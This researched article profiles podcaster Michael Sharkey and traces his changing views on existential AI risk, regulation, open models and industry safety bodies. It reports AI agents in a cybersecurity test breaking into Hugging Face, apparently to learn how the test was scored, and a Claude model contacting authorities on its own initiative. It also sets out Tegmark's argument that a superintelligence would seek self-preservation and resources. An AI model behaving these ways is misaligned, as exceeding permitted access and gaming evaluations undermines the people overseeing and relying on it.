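# Michael Sharkey's views on AI progress and safety debates on the This Day in AI podcast

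## Who is Michael Sharkey, and what kind of record is This Day in AI?

Michael (Mike) Sharkey is an Australian software entrepreneur who has hosted *This Day in AI*, a podcast and YouTube show about artificial intelligence, with his brother Chris since 2023. Most episodes deal with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Companies train these models on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the models can then answer questions, write and code. Sharkey builds commercial software on top of them, tries new ones as they come out, and tells listeners what he thinks of them. He is not an AI researcher or a policy specialist.

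In between, he talks about whether AI is dangerous, who should regulate it and which companies deserve trust. He mixes these opinions with songs, pranks and advertising for his own product, so it helps to know first what he sells and how the show works.

### Career

The Michael Sharkey on the podcast also co-founded the marketing software company Autopilot, now Ortto. The technology news site The Next Web reports in *Canva acquires Simtheory and Ortto in a twin deal* (2026) that the brothers behind Ortto launched an AI podcast in 2023, and that a second company, Simtheory, grew out of it.

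Autopilot sold marketing automation software, which sends a business's customers emails, texts and paper mail on a schedule that depends on what each customer does. Autopilot's own site said that three brothers, Chris, Mike and Peter, founded the company in Sydney in 2012. *Australia's Autopilot raises $7m round* (Woodman, 2015), which covered an investment led by the American software company Salesforce, gave the same year and founders. Other accounts, including Ortto's *About us*, put the founding in 2015, when the main product went on sale. A 2015 Business Insider profile listed Mike as chief executive and described Chris as "the tech brains".

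In 2018 the brothers decided to return to Australia and rebuild the product from scratch, and in March 2022 they renamed it Ortto. Capital Brief's *Canva acquires Simtheory and Ortto in push to become AI-powered work platform* reports that Ortto had raised US$32 million from Salesforce Ventures and two other funds before its sale. Sharkey was still chief executive in March 2025, two years into the podcast, when Ortto quoted him in an announcement of new AI features for marketers.

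His role in an earlier company, the Australian holiday-rental site Stayz, is less clear. Fairfax Digital bought Stayz in 2006, and HomeAway bought it in 2013 for $225 million. Canva, the Sydney design-software company that now employs the brothers, calls them the founders of Stayz. An older author biography, BusinessCollective's *Mike Sharkey*, makes the safer claim that he "helped build" Stayz and a digital marketing agency, Sharkey Media.

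Canva bought Simtheory and Ortto together in April 2026 for an undisclosed price. Sharkey was chief executive of both. He and Chris agreed to take leadership roles in Canva's AI and marketing-technology teams. Ortto promised customers in a farewell note, signed "Mike & Chris", that the product would continue unchanged.

This background is at odds with the show's persona. *This Day in AI Podcast* introduces its hosts as "two proudly average tech enthusiasts" and promises "No PhDs. No Silicon Valley insights." The first part of that promise is fair, since neither host claims to be an expert on how models work inside or on the research into making them safe. The second part is mostly a joke, since Michael Sharkey has raised money from Salesforce, kept an office in San Francisco and sold two companies in a day. He knows a good deal about what models cost and whether they can do office work, and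 his opinions on those subjects deserve more weight than his opinions on how an AI far beyond human ability would behave.

### The show

The tenth episode came out on 14 April 2023, according to an episode list for This Day in AI Podcast. If the brothers released episodes weekly from the start, they began in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. The tenth episode already had most of the elements of later episodes. It opened with a fake Joe Rogan, covered Amazon's new AI products and a research paper on simulated people, and included an update on Chris's "GamblingGPT".

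The brothers first described the podcast soberly, promising an hour of talk about AI's growing influence on technology and society. That description is still in the Great Australian Pods directory entry, *This Day In AI*. The current one is self-mocking and offers "mediocre hot takes", prank calls and "attempts at using AI for phishing attacks on their mother".

That last item is partly serious. In April 2026 the hosts used OpenAI's new image model to forge a letter from a local council, then rang their mother, who believed it. Chris also posted a forged development approval, with the real mayor's name on it, to a local Facebook group, and deleted it when somebody tagged the mayor. The hosts called the exercise "parody fraud" and the model "genuinely terrifying". The experiment was crude, since its one victim had good reason to trust the caller, but it showed how little skill a convincing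 forgery now takes.

The ordinary tests are closer to product reviews. The hosts give a new model a job, watch it work and compare the result with last month's favourite. In March 2026 they had AI build working copies of two well-known office products, Trello and Microsoft Teams, from single prompts, and invited listeners to sign up and use them. In February they asked two rival models to build a "Geoffrey Hinton Doom Center", named after the computer scientist whose warnings about AI are a running joke on the show. The hosts have no fixed scoring rules and rarely make more than a few attempts, so a verdict reflects one week's use by two experienced people. Their tests can still reveal problems that a benchmark misses, such as a clever model being too slow to work with.

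The brothers also use AI music tools to make "diss tracks", in which one AI model insults its competitors, and they release some of them on Spotify. In 2024, by their own account, they convinced a record label to sign an AI-generated artist.

By mid-May 2026 the Sharkeys had published 142 episodes, about 180 hours of audio, with a median length of an hour and 13 minutes. In June, *This Day in AI Podcast*, from the podcast-analysis service StationLM, counted 148, perhaps because the sites treat repeats and extras differently. Episode numbers can't settle the count, because the hosts switched to decimals after 99 and two separate episodes are both "EP99.38". The latest episode is dated 8 May 2026, and a directory page from 12 November 2026 still listed it first, with the total unchanged at 142.

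So the regular record runs from early 2023 to the spring of 2026. The hosts were away for seven weeks after 6 March, a period that included the sale to Canva, and came back for only two episodes before the regular run ended.

The show's total audience is hard to establish. On Castbox, one of many podcast apps, the show had 619 subscribers and 10,639 plays, but those figures exclude YouTube, Apple and Spotify. Some listeners are devoted. One wrote in an Apple review that they never buy or use anything the hosts don't recommend.

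### Simtheory and the commercial interest

That review matters because the hosts have a product to sell, Simtheory, a workspace where a team can switch between AI models from different companies instead of subscribing to one. A trade blog, Enterprise DNA (2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the suppliers. Customers can also set up agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Nicastro's *Canva Acquires Simtheory and Ortto, Pushes Into Agentic AI and Marketing Automation* reproduces an example in which a Simtheory assistant pulls sales leads from a customer database, judges how promising each one is and writes the results into a spreadsheet.

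The podcast advertises Simtheory, which also grew out of it. A link to Simtheory usually comes first in the show notes, the unsigned text that accompanies each episode. For one 2025 episode, the Sharkeys added a code for $10 off. In another, they spent more than a quarter of an hour on a new video-making feature, between a segment on the future of business software and one on a Stanford study of job losses. As early as 2024, they were sending listeners to Simtheory to try Google's and Meta's latest models.

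This could bias his judgement on several questions. The AI companies supply Simtheory but also compete with it, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell ChatGPT and Claude directly to the same offices. When Anthropic launched a plan for teams in 2024, the hosts discussed whether a business should commit to a single model. Simtheory sells access to all the models, so it benefits if businesses don't commit to one.

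Prices are an even more sensitive subject. AI companies charge software firms by the token, a fragment of a word, but sell their own apps for a flat monthly fee. If that fee doesn't cover the cost, a reseller who pays by the token cannot match it. In April 2026 the brothers argued that consumers pay only 5.5% of what their use costs, and mentioned using $1.5 million of cloud credits in two months. The argument may well be right, but it is also the complaint one would expect from someone in Sharkey's position.

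He has a similar stake in open models, which the hosts usually call "open source". Anyone can download and run an open model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Many firms can then host the same model and compete on price, and no single laboratory can cut a reseller off. Anybody in Simtheory's business would want more open models and dislike rules that made them scarce.

Harsh reviews count little, if at all, against the suspicion. Sharkey and his brother have called one Google model "a disgrace" and one Anthropic release a regression, but a business that offers many companies' models loses little by criticizing one of them. It would count for more if he kept saying that one laboratory's model was plainly the best, since that weakens the case for paying to have a choice. The hosts said this about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 during stretches of early 2026.

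Statements that hurt his other business are also some evidence of sincerity. A March 2026 episode, released while he was still running a subscription software company, included the argument that "every $99/month SaaS tool might be about to die" (SaaS is software that customers rent over the internet). But the same episode presented the AI workspace as the replacement for such tools, and Simtheory sells an AI workspace, so the argument could also help his AI business.

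The best way to check whether Simtheory shaped one of Sharkey's opinions is to see how long he has held it. Simtheory developed out of tools that the brothers built to produce the podcast, so an opinion he already held in the first months of 2023 is unlikely to have started as a sales pitch for it. His commercial interest bears directly on prices and open models, but much less on whether AI could wipe out humanity. Everyone who sells AI has a reason not to frighten customers, yet some of the loudest warnings come from people who sell the models themselves.

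The sale to Canva has since changed Sharkey's commercial interest. In October 2026 Canva launched its own image generator, its first according to Mirchandani's *Canva enters the AI image generation race with Craft* (2026). Two weeks later it cut 1,271 jobs, 22% of its staff. Novaknown's *Canva Hits 1,271 Jobs After Its Users Drifted to ChatGPT* (2026) attributed part of Canva's trouble to people who now make their posters in ChatGPT. Sharkey's new employer therefore competes with OpenAI more directly than Simtheory did. But only the last two episodes came after the purchase, so this affects very little of what he has said on the show.

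### How to read the record

Some episodes have transcripts with speaker labels on the show's own pages. These are the best written evidence because they separate Michael's words from Chris's. They contain transcription errors, so an odd word or garbled name may be a mishearing. For many other episodes, the show notes are the only written record.

Quoting Michael from the notes is risky, because several from 2026 begin "So Chris, this week", as though he were speaking, and then refer to "Mike" in the third person a few lines later. The notes are evidence of what an episode covered and of the show's tone, but not of Michael's words, even where a line sounds like him.

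Titles are a worse guide to the hosts' views, since they write them to be funny or to win clicks. They headed a segment in one episode "Horrific Job Losses For Young People Thanks To AI" and another in February 2026 "The AI Job Apocalypse Isn't Real". The first segment was about a research paper and the second was about layoffs at two companies, Block and WiseTech, but someone who read only the chapter lists might conclude that the brothers had changed their minds. One set of show notes also includes the line "Some folks fear what I might do", which is a lyric from an AI-made song narrated by an AI.

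The brothers also do not speak for each other. They interrupt, tease and disagree, and in May 2026 they argued about whether OpenAI's planned phone was "genius or doomed". When Chris called his own programming skills "useless" in March 2026, he was speaking as the programmer of the pair, and his remark is not evidence of how Michael sees his own skills.

The date of a remark also matters, because the hosts react quickly and soon revise their opinions. On 24 April 2026 they wondered whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was "vaporware", a product that exists only as an announcement, because they couldn't yet access it through their own software. Two weeks later they had used it and thought it was great. An opinion that Sharkey repeats over months, in different moods and about different companies, is better evidence of what he believes than a first impression like this.

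### Terms in the safety debate

When the hosts turn from products to the future of AI, they use terms they seldom explain. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and a "doomer", always a mocking word on the show, is someone who thinks such a catastrophe is likely. Regulatory capture is the older idea that rules can end up benefiting the companies they were meant to restrain. In arguments about AI, it usually means the suspicion that the big laboratories talk up the danger to get laws that only they can afford to obey.

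## What has he said about the danger of advanced AI?

Michael Sharkey's fullest statement about existential risk is also one of his earliest. In late April 2023, in episode 12 of This Day in AI Podcast, he said he couldn't sleep after reading a TIME article before bed a couple of nights earlier. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher who wrote the book *Life 3.0*, had written the article, titled *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. Michael called the article "truly scary" and urged everyone to read it.

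### The argument that kept him awake

Tegmark compared the public reaction to AI with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which a comet is heading for Earth and media personalities would rather discuss something else. In his argument, which the brothers read out and paraphrased, an AI that can do AI research designs a better AI, which designs a better one again, until the result is far beyond human ability. He argued that this could happen without larger language models. Einstein's brain did better physics than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, after learning from much less data and running on 12 watts, so he concluded that far more efficient designs must be possible.

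The next step in the argument is that a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, because it can't pursue the goal if it's switched off and can pursue it better with more energy and materials. It could harm people without hating them. Tegmark imagined an AI that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere so that metal corrodes less. He thought it more likely that people would die from some side effect they couldn't predict, much as West African rhinos died out because humans wanted their horns and destroyed their habitat.

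Tegmark compared people who say that AI can't have goals to someone who is being chased by a heat-seeking missile and doesn't worry because it has no inner motivation. The comparison is fair in that a machine can pursue a target without feeling anything, but engineers gave the missile its target. Tegmark's conclusion follows only if somebody builds a system with a goal so open-ended that no amount of success is enough, or if training produces one by accident. A model that finishes its job and stops has much less reason to hoard anything. Neither brother raised this objection. Michael went straight from the argument to his kids, saying that some nights he looked at them and wondered how long was left before AI got out of control and had no need for humans.

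He also read out a figure from the article, that half of AI researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more. The figure matches a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, but only about 17% of the researchers it contacted replied, and the question with a median answer of 10% covered permanent, severe loss of human power as well as extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a follow-up by Grace and colleagues with 2,778 respondents, found that between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. "Half" is therefore near the top of the range, though 38% is still a large share. These estimates are guesses by people who know how to build AI, and predicting its effects on the world takes a different skill.

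Michael opened the episode with Tegmark's list of things people were once supposed to avoid doing with powerful AI: teaching it to code, connecting it to the internet, giving it a public API (which lets outside programmers build on it) and starting an arms race. He noted that companies had already done all four.

### Inevitability and curiosity

Michael first responded by questioning the AI race. A month earlier, Tegmark's institute had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Michael said he had "really come round" to the idea that humanity can choose the future it wants, though not necessarily to the pause. He asked whether competition and the chance to make money should determine that future.

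Chris thought this was beside the point. He said that the people building AI love the work, and that whoever automates whole industries will collect the income. He added that some "psychos" at Google want machines to overtake us. "I don't think there is an ethical debate to be had," he said, arguing that it would make no difference. He thought people should work out how to protect themselves, or their countries, in the world that was coming.

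Within a few minutes Michael had mostly come to the same conclusion. He felt that nothing would stop AI. Chris had given reasons, but Michael mostly described a feeling, a "weird deep motivation" to see it play out. "Like I literally wanna witness it," he said. He was scared for his children. He hoped AI might cure disease if people could harness it, though he had not yet seen evidence that they could. He was also "weirdly excited" about the birth of AGI. Chris admitted to the same curiosity and said he felt bad about it.

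The brothers were right that the industry wouldn't pause, but governments and companies can still decide how fast to go, how much testing to require and what kinds of systems to build. Laws and costs also affect the investment that drives the race, as they do in other industries.

Chris's own comparisons weaken his argument that there is nothing to debate. He likened advanced AI to a cliff that exists whether or not anyone likes it, but people walking towards a cliff can stop before they reach it. He also compared AI to a child whom parents can influence until about the age of seven, and asked when people would lose their influence over AI. If there is such a moment, an ethical debate could make a difference before then. Later in the episode he said that it would be wrong to ignore even a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is also hard to reconcile with his argument.

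Michael's version is softer, and harder to refute because it is barely an argument. Someone can want to see how the story ends and still think people should try to change the ending. In practice, though, his attitude was close to one that Tegmark was complaining about. Michael read aloud the article's line listing the most influential responses to the danger as denial, mockery and resignation, then recognised some resignation in himself. He said he had taken to building funny little AI agents to "have a bit of fun while we've still got time".

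### Loss of purpose and merging with AI

Michael could also imagine a bad future in which nobody dies. In it, progress stalls when AI is docile and can cure cancer or solve any other problem on request, like a household appliance. He worried that people would then stop bothering to learn or do anything and would sit around depressed, because there would be "no journey anymore in life".

Chris replied that people don't have to be in charge, or the best at something, to enjoy it. He mentioned the arts, learning for pleasure and time with family. Michael said "Yeah, potentially" and returned to Tegmark.

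Chess is some evidence for Chris's view, since computers have beaten the best players for decades and millions of people still play. But Chris was answering a question about pleasure, and Michael's worry was more about being needed. A doctor, or a parent whose wages support a family, gets something from being needed that a hobby may not replace. Michael had spent his working life starting companies, so he might feel that loss more than most.

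A month later, Michael discussed how people might keep up with a superintelligence. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, had just received US approval for its first human trial. Michael described Musk's view that people can compete with superintelligence only by becoming AI themselves. Michael himself said that if superintelligence is as big a breakthrough as people expect, humans will probably have to "become part ai, part human" to understand its discoveries. He wasn't sure how he felt about this future, which he called weird but also the most likely one. Later in the episode, he said he would probably get an implant eventually.

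This time it was Chris who was unsettled, by a chip that could send signals into the brain. He found it exciting when models developed unexpected abilities, but he said an AI that understood brain signals better than people do might also work out how to operate the brain.

His objection is stronger than he made it sound. People would merge with AI because it had become too clever for them to follow, so they would have no good way to check what it was putting into their heads. An implant might help them use a trustworthy AI, but it wouldn't help them judge whether the AI was trustworthy. Michael had mentioned a related risk earlier in the conversation, when he remarked that somebody could use the chips to turn humans into a robot army.

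### Geoffrey Hinton and the change of tone

By November 2023 the podcast sounded much less fearful. One episode that month covered the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI signed by world leaders, and its notes listed "why Geoffrey Hinton just won't stop fearmongering" as another topic. Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's models. He left Google in 2023 and, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World*, began a campaign to convince governments, companies and the public that his life's work might lead to human extinction.

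Sharkey and his co-host kept joking. In June 2024 they opened episode 65 with a 13-minute segment called "Fun with AI yet everyone is doom and gloom". Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics that October, and the show covered it in episode 81. In May 2025 the hosts asked "Will Claude Call the Cops?" after Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, sometimes tried to alert the authorities or the press when testers gave it email access and evidence that its user was committing serious wrongdoing.

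A recording from January 2026 is better evidence of what Michael himself thought. In This Day in AI Podcast's *2026 Existential Crisis, Claude Code Hype & Is SaaS Dead?* (2026), the brothers played a clip, sent by a listener, of the end of a public talk Hinton had just given in Hobart, Tasmania. The event's host asks Hinton whether he would stay to answer questions, and he says he would rather get back to writing his book. Chris guessed that Hinton must need the money. Michael disagreed: "I think this guy cares about being relevant." The brothers later continued the joke by announcing their own "Still Relevant" tour and warning fans that they wouldn't be taking questions in Tasmania.

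The clip is poor evidence for Michael's theory, because a man who craved attention would probably have stayed in a room full of people who wanted to ask him things. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), a telephone interview recorded just after he learned of the prize, Hinton did say that safety research was urgently needed and that he hoped the award would make people take his fears more seriously. But anyone who sincerely held those fears would hope for the same. According to the summary in TechStuff's *The Story* (2025), he thinks digital beings more intelligent than humans will pose an "existential threat" without adequate safeguards and regulation. Michael had lost a night's sleep over a similar argument.

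The clip also included part of an argument. Shortly before the host wrapped up, a voice that is evidently Hinton's said that once an AI's inner voice is no longer English, "We won't know what it's thinking." Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of trouble. Chris dismissed the idea that the inner voice was English and asked, "Didn't he invent this crap?" Michael didn't discuss the point. Later evidence supports Hinton's concern. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

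Hinton's poor record on dates is a better reason to be sceptical of him than vanity. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, and hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists. Sharkey and Sharkey had touched on this in September 2025, in a segment they called "Radiologists are STILL RELEVANT". But Hinton's warning about losing control of a superintelligence doesn't depend on a date, so his failed prediction about radiology does little to refute it.

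### Did he change his mind?

In the January 2026 episode, Michael said he was "more bullish than I've ever been before" about AI at work. He immediately added that the changes were gradual and that embedding AI everywhere in society would take a lot of time and problem-solving. He didn't discuss whether a superintelligence would be safe.

That differs from 2023, when he wondered how long his children had. If he now expects slow progress, the danger would feel less urgent even if he has never found a flaw in Tegmark's reasoning, which he didn't rebut in January. The evidence supports a change in his manner and probably in how fast he expects AI to progress, but it doesn't show that he stopped believing a superintelligence could be dangerous.

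His mood was never steady. In episode 12, he said Tegmark had brought him "back to that dark place" after a mostly positive spell. Later in the episode, he described looking down at people on a city street and wondering how many of them had got anything useful out of AI. He said he found it helpful himself, but not life-changing. He expressed both fear and scepticism in April 2023, and seems to have moved between them depending on what he had just read or used.

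In episode 12, he had also said that big energy breakthroughs and the mass construction of server farms would be a warning that the dangerous kind of AI wasn't far off. He thought the construction had more or less begun. Companies have since built far more server farms, so by his own test he should be more worried now than he was then.

The change is a little ironic, because in 2023 Michael complained that commenters had mocked the brothers for taking AI too seriously and told them that a language model was "just predicting the next word". By 2026 the brothers were mocking other people for taking AI too seriously.

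### Present-day misuse and the end of the record

The danger that most impressed the brothers in 2026 was forgery, a much smaller one than extinction. In *We Committed Fraud with OpenAI's New Image Model (and Called Mum)* (2026), an April episode of This Day in AI Podcast, Michael fooled his mother with a forged council letter. The brothers then discussed where else such a forgery might work, including expense claims, online identity checks that ask for a photo of a licence, and evidence in court. A friend who is a judge had asked them whether any model could reliably detect fake photos, and they didn't see how one could.

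They were most worried about minor cases. A court can call an expert witness when a photograph decides a big trial, but nobody can afford one for every disputed receipt. One brother pointed out that people could always forge documents with Photoshop. Judging from the exchange, Michael thought the new model's speed and realism took the problem to "a whole new level". They said OpenAI's previous image model had refused nearly everything they tried. The new one did not refuse, and neither did the cheap Chinese language model Chris used to direct it.

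Even so, one of the brothers said he was glad that the labs weren't holding such models back. This resembles their attitude in 2023, when they expected harm but wanted to see the technology anyway. The attitude is easier to defend here because a victim can often recover from a forged receipt and the public can learn to distrust photographs, whereas no one could learn from extinction.

In the same episode, one brother, probably Michael, was skeptical of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company had listed in a table of test results beside its new release, Opus 4.7. He called it "clearly just like a media narrative thing", thought the model must be completely unaffordable to run, and said he would believe it when he saw it. The transcript has no speaker names, but the remark comes in the middle of complaints by someone who had gone back to the older Opus 4.6, and the show notes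 identify that person as Mike.

Waiting to try a product is sensible for a reviewer but works less well for judging danger, because a company may withhold its most capable model from the public. The scepticism was also wrong in this case. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) noted in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that Mythos Preview had that same April become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

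The brothers took the security risks of agents more seriously. One of them, probably Chris, warned that companies were letting agents install and run code from strangers, which criminals could use to steal the companies' data. He wanted a kind of firewall that would inspect everything an agent sent out. His brother said he was convinced and asked how to invest.

The regular run of episodes ended two weeks later, so Michael has no recorded reaction to the July attack in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. That is closer to Tegmark's worry about what a system might do to achieve a goal than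 to the criminals the brothers had in mind in April.

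## What does he think of AI regulation and open models?

Almost everything known about Michael Sharkey's opinions on regulation comes from three episodes recorded between May and July 2023. In these episodes, he distrusted both the companies that asked for rules and the governments that would write them. He wanted everyone to have access to AI and to see what people would build with it before anyone restricted it.

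### Altman's tour and the EU threat

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that governments should regulate AI, and suggested licences for the most capable models. He then toured the world to meet politicians and developers. In London the next week he told Reuters that the EU's draft AI Act "would be over-regulating", and that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply.

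This Day in AI covered the threat within days, and Michael said he couldn't stop laughing about it. "Does he understand how stupid this sounds?" he asked. He wished OpenAI would "just focus on innovating and releasing great products, not trying to be gods."

Chris went further, accusing Altman of wanting rules only from regulators he could influence. He said Altman "wants to regulate everyone else, not himself." He also thought OpenAI had lost the leverage to dictate terms to whole continents because Anthropic's Claude was now so good. Michael was less sure, since everyone had heard of ChatGPT.

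Altman could want regulation and still think a particular bill was bad without contradicting himself. His position would look worse if he turned out to object to every rule that applied to his own products.

### The regulatory capture argument

The brothers had worked out their suspicion a week earlier, in episode 15 of This Day in AI Podcast. Their argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI was losing its lead. A leaked Google document had warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out, and open models were improving fast.
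2. Licences would protect that lead, because a large company can pay for the lawyers and tests while volunteers who give a model away cannot.
3. Frightened politicians are more likely to create licences. Michael said that anyone who wanted a moat would "go to politicians and spread fear about AI", and he felt that Altman was doing so.
4. Altman didn't behave like a frightened man. Chris asked why he had rushed to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 if he thought they were dangerous.

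Chris said he was completely convinced. Michael gave more of the other side. He told listeners that Altman had asked Congress to regulate OpenAI and spare small companies, and he wondered whether OpenAI had seen something the public hadn't.

Fixed costs hurt small firms most in any industry, so the point about licences is strong. The point about haste is weak because a company can fear a technology and still hurry if it expects a less careful rival to build it anyway, and the brothers themselves thought nobody could stop AI.

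They also struggled to find a motive. Altman had testified that he owned no shares in OpenAI, so Michael decided that the motive was "obviously power". A theory that can switch from money to power whenever money doesn't fit is very hard to disprove. Even a selfish motive wouldn't make the rule bad, because a company can profit from a law that the public also needs. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist with no chatbot business to protect, gave the Senate similar warnings that July.

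OpenAI answered that it wanted strict oversight of future systems and lighter rules for current ones. Altman objected that the EU draft could class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk systems, with heavy obligations attached. He said OpenAI would try to comply, and two days after the threat he said it had no plans to leave. In the same week, OpenAI proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites. Companies and open-source projects working below a high capability threshold would not need a licence from it.

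That proposal is evidence against Chris's version of the charge, since its toughest rules would have fallen on OpenAI and a handful of rivals. But it would also have exempted everything OpenAI sold at the time. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the high-risk category. The brothers had good reason to suspect that Altman preferred rules that wouldn't affect him yet.

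### Computing power, democracy and impatience

OpenAI's plan for superintelligence depended on tracking computing power and energy. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so an inspector could find a big project from its hardware and electricity use without seeing any code. Michael read out OpenAI's remark that tracking gave "some hope" of making the plan work in practice. He didn't object, and was mostly pleased that it fitted his prediction that a surge in energy use would be a sign of AGI.

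Chris agreed that control of hardware and energy would matter, but saw a weakness in it because smaller models were starting to do what had once needed large ones. Tracking also works better for training than for use, because running a copy of a released model takes far less equipment than training it did.

OpenAI had also offered grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide how AI should behave. Michael described the suggested prototype, which shows a person a statement, for example that an AI assistant shouldn't adapt to its user's views on drugs. The person agrees, disagrees or skips it, and explains why. The system then describes the two main camps, tells the person which one they belong to, and asks what both could accept.

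He thought this was "actually very clever", and joked that it might be a tool for polarised Americans. But he didn't believe any system could find common ground on governing AI. A tool wouldn't need to find general agreement to be useful, since democracies pass laws all the time without it, and finding a few shared demands would still help. Chris objected that an AI might ignore whatever people decided. He was right that somebody would have to solve that problem, but people would still need a way to choose the rules.

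Michael soon lost patience with the subject. He called the grants "crap" and Altman's trip a "world tour of ego boosting", and said he wanted to see a paraplegic walk and a stroke victim get their voice back. A good counterargument came up in the same episode. The US regulator had just approved Neuralink's trial, so it was already overseeing the kind of treatment he was hoping for.

### What he would and wouldn't regulate

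In episode 15 Michael said he had "no idea" how he would regulate AI if he were in charge, but that he would take "the sit back and wait approach" because the models weren't yet risky enough. He said the EU was well ahead of the US, though he didn't necessarily agree with its rules and trusted none of the people writing them. Chris was more favourable, and thought that regulation was needed, that the EU's effort came "from a more pure place", and that governments shouldn't be expected to get it right immediately.

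Michael suggested that a paper on personalised scam emails might strengthen the case for government control of models. Chris replied that freely available models could already write such emails, and Michael concluded that people would "just have to adapt". Later they watched a clip of the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey promoting software for autonomous weapons. Chris said the software needed "some bloody regulation". Michael found it scary and wanted it disconnected from the internet, but he also gave the counterargument that China would build such weapons if America didn't.

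By episode 25, which podm8, a podcast directory, dates to 28 July 2023, he had found a use of AI that he did want to restrict. He had made a chatbot imitation of a friend who was away surfing, using about 20 of the friend's messages and some facts about his life. It was convincing enough that he wondered whether a fraudster could text the friend's mother from a "new number" and pass her security questions. Add a realistic copy of the friend's voice, he said, and "you do need the regulation", or at least some constraint. (Four weeks later, podm8 lists "Phishing Our Mother" among the show's topics.)

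He also wanted a law to guarantee access to AI. In May he compared AI to electricity, water and sewerage, and said he didn't want anyone to control it. In July, while he and Chris discussed who would get to use the best models, he warned of a "two class society" of smart people with AI and "dumb humans" without it. He suggested that an independent body could provide a standard model to everyone, or license companies to supply it as they supply electricity. Chris pointed out that a government's model would "really, really love the government".

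The comparison with electricity supports Michael's case for access but not his case for waiting. Electricity companies must follow detailed safety rules, and most people want both the supply and the rules. A country could guarantee access to AI and still require companies to test new models before releasing them.

### The case for open models

The brothers' main argument was that the technology was already out. Chris compared it to bronze, which nobody could keep to themselves once people knew how to make it. He told listeners to save copies of every model they could in case governments tried to ban them. Michael called AI "essentially a virus" and doubted that a licence would stop a criminal who already had a model on his computer.

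Chris made most of the argument about competition. Meta had released its Llama 2 model in July 2023, and he said that a business running its own copy could adapt it without worrying that a supplier would unexpectedly change it. He thought Meta's strategy was shrewd because giving away good models kept competitors from gaining a lasting advantage and got outside programmers to make tools for Meta's technology. He accepted a listener's correction that Llama 2 wasn't strictly open source, since Meta attached conditions to its use.

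Michael was more interested in privacy and control. He wondered whether the ChatGPT phone app was one of the greatest information-harvesting exercises in history, and he liked the idea of people having AI build them private software, such as a photo library that runs on their own phone. He also feared that if the law forced everyone to rent models from a few big vendors, governments could control what the models could output. He held these views before Simtheory gave him much commercial reason to.

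Chris added that open software has a good security record because outsiders can inspect it. The comparison with open models is limited, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to find a mistake. Fixes to open models are also harder to distribute. Michael mentioned that a newly published weakness no longer worked on the companies' own chatbots when he tried it, but still worked on Llama 2.

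The strongest objection is that nobody can recall a model's weights after releasing them. If a model turns out to be dangerous, its maker can't withdraw the copies, see who is misusing them or stop people from removing the safeguards. The fact that AI is already out is a reason not to ban the models of 2023, but it doesn't justify releasing a more capable one. Elizabeth Seger, who directs technology policy at the British think tank Demos, reports in Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* that there is wide agreement that a model might one day be too dangerous to release. People disagree about when that will happen and how capable the model would have to be.

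Chris made much of this objection himself in episode 25. He said that anyone could run open models at any scale and change them to suit their purposes, so open models were probably a bigger threat to safety than closed ones. Michael didn't answer him.

Open models have since become far more capable. In July 2026, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote in *Oxide and Friends* that the Chinese model Kimi K3 showed open models were "toe-to-toe" with the best closed ones. The brothers were right that regulation wouldn't eliminate open models, but a mistake about which ones to release could now do more damage.

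### The "AI cartel"

Chris made his remark about safety because OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had just founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Members had to build and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint projects. Michael called the criteria "the biggest bullshit statement on planet Earth" and the forum "just a club where they can push their agenda". The word "cartel" in the episode's title came from Twitter replies that he read out with approval.

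His best evidence was that Meta wasn't a member. If the founders were really worried about safety, he argued, they would have asked the biggest maker of open models to join. Meta did join, along with Amazon, in May 2024, which badly weakens that argument. A cartel normally fixes prices or limits production. Michael offered no evidence that the forum did either, so "lobby group" would have been a fairer name for what he described.

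That week he also played a clip of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling the Senate that AI might make biological weapons easier to build within two or three years. Michael couldn't see why a company would develop something dangerous and say "please stop us". But a company that stops alone may just hand the lead to its rivals, while a law would stop them all at once. Michael admitted that he went back and forth, and that these people might "know a bit more than we do", but his "natural instinct" was that governments would censor the public's models and keep the best for themselves.

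### The executive order and the Bletchley Declaration

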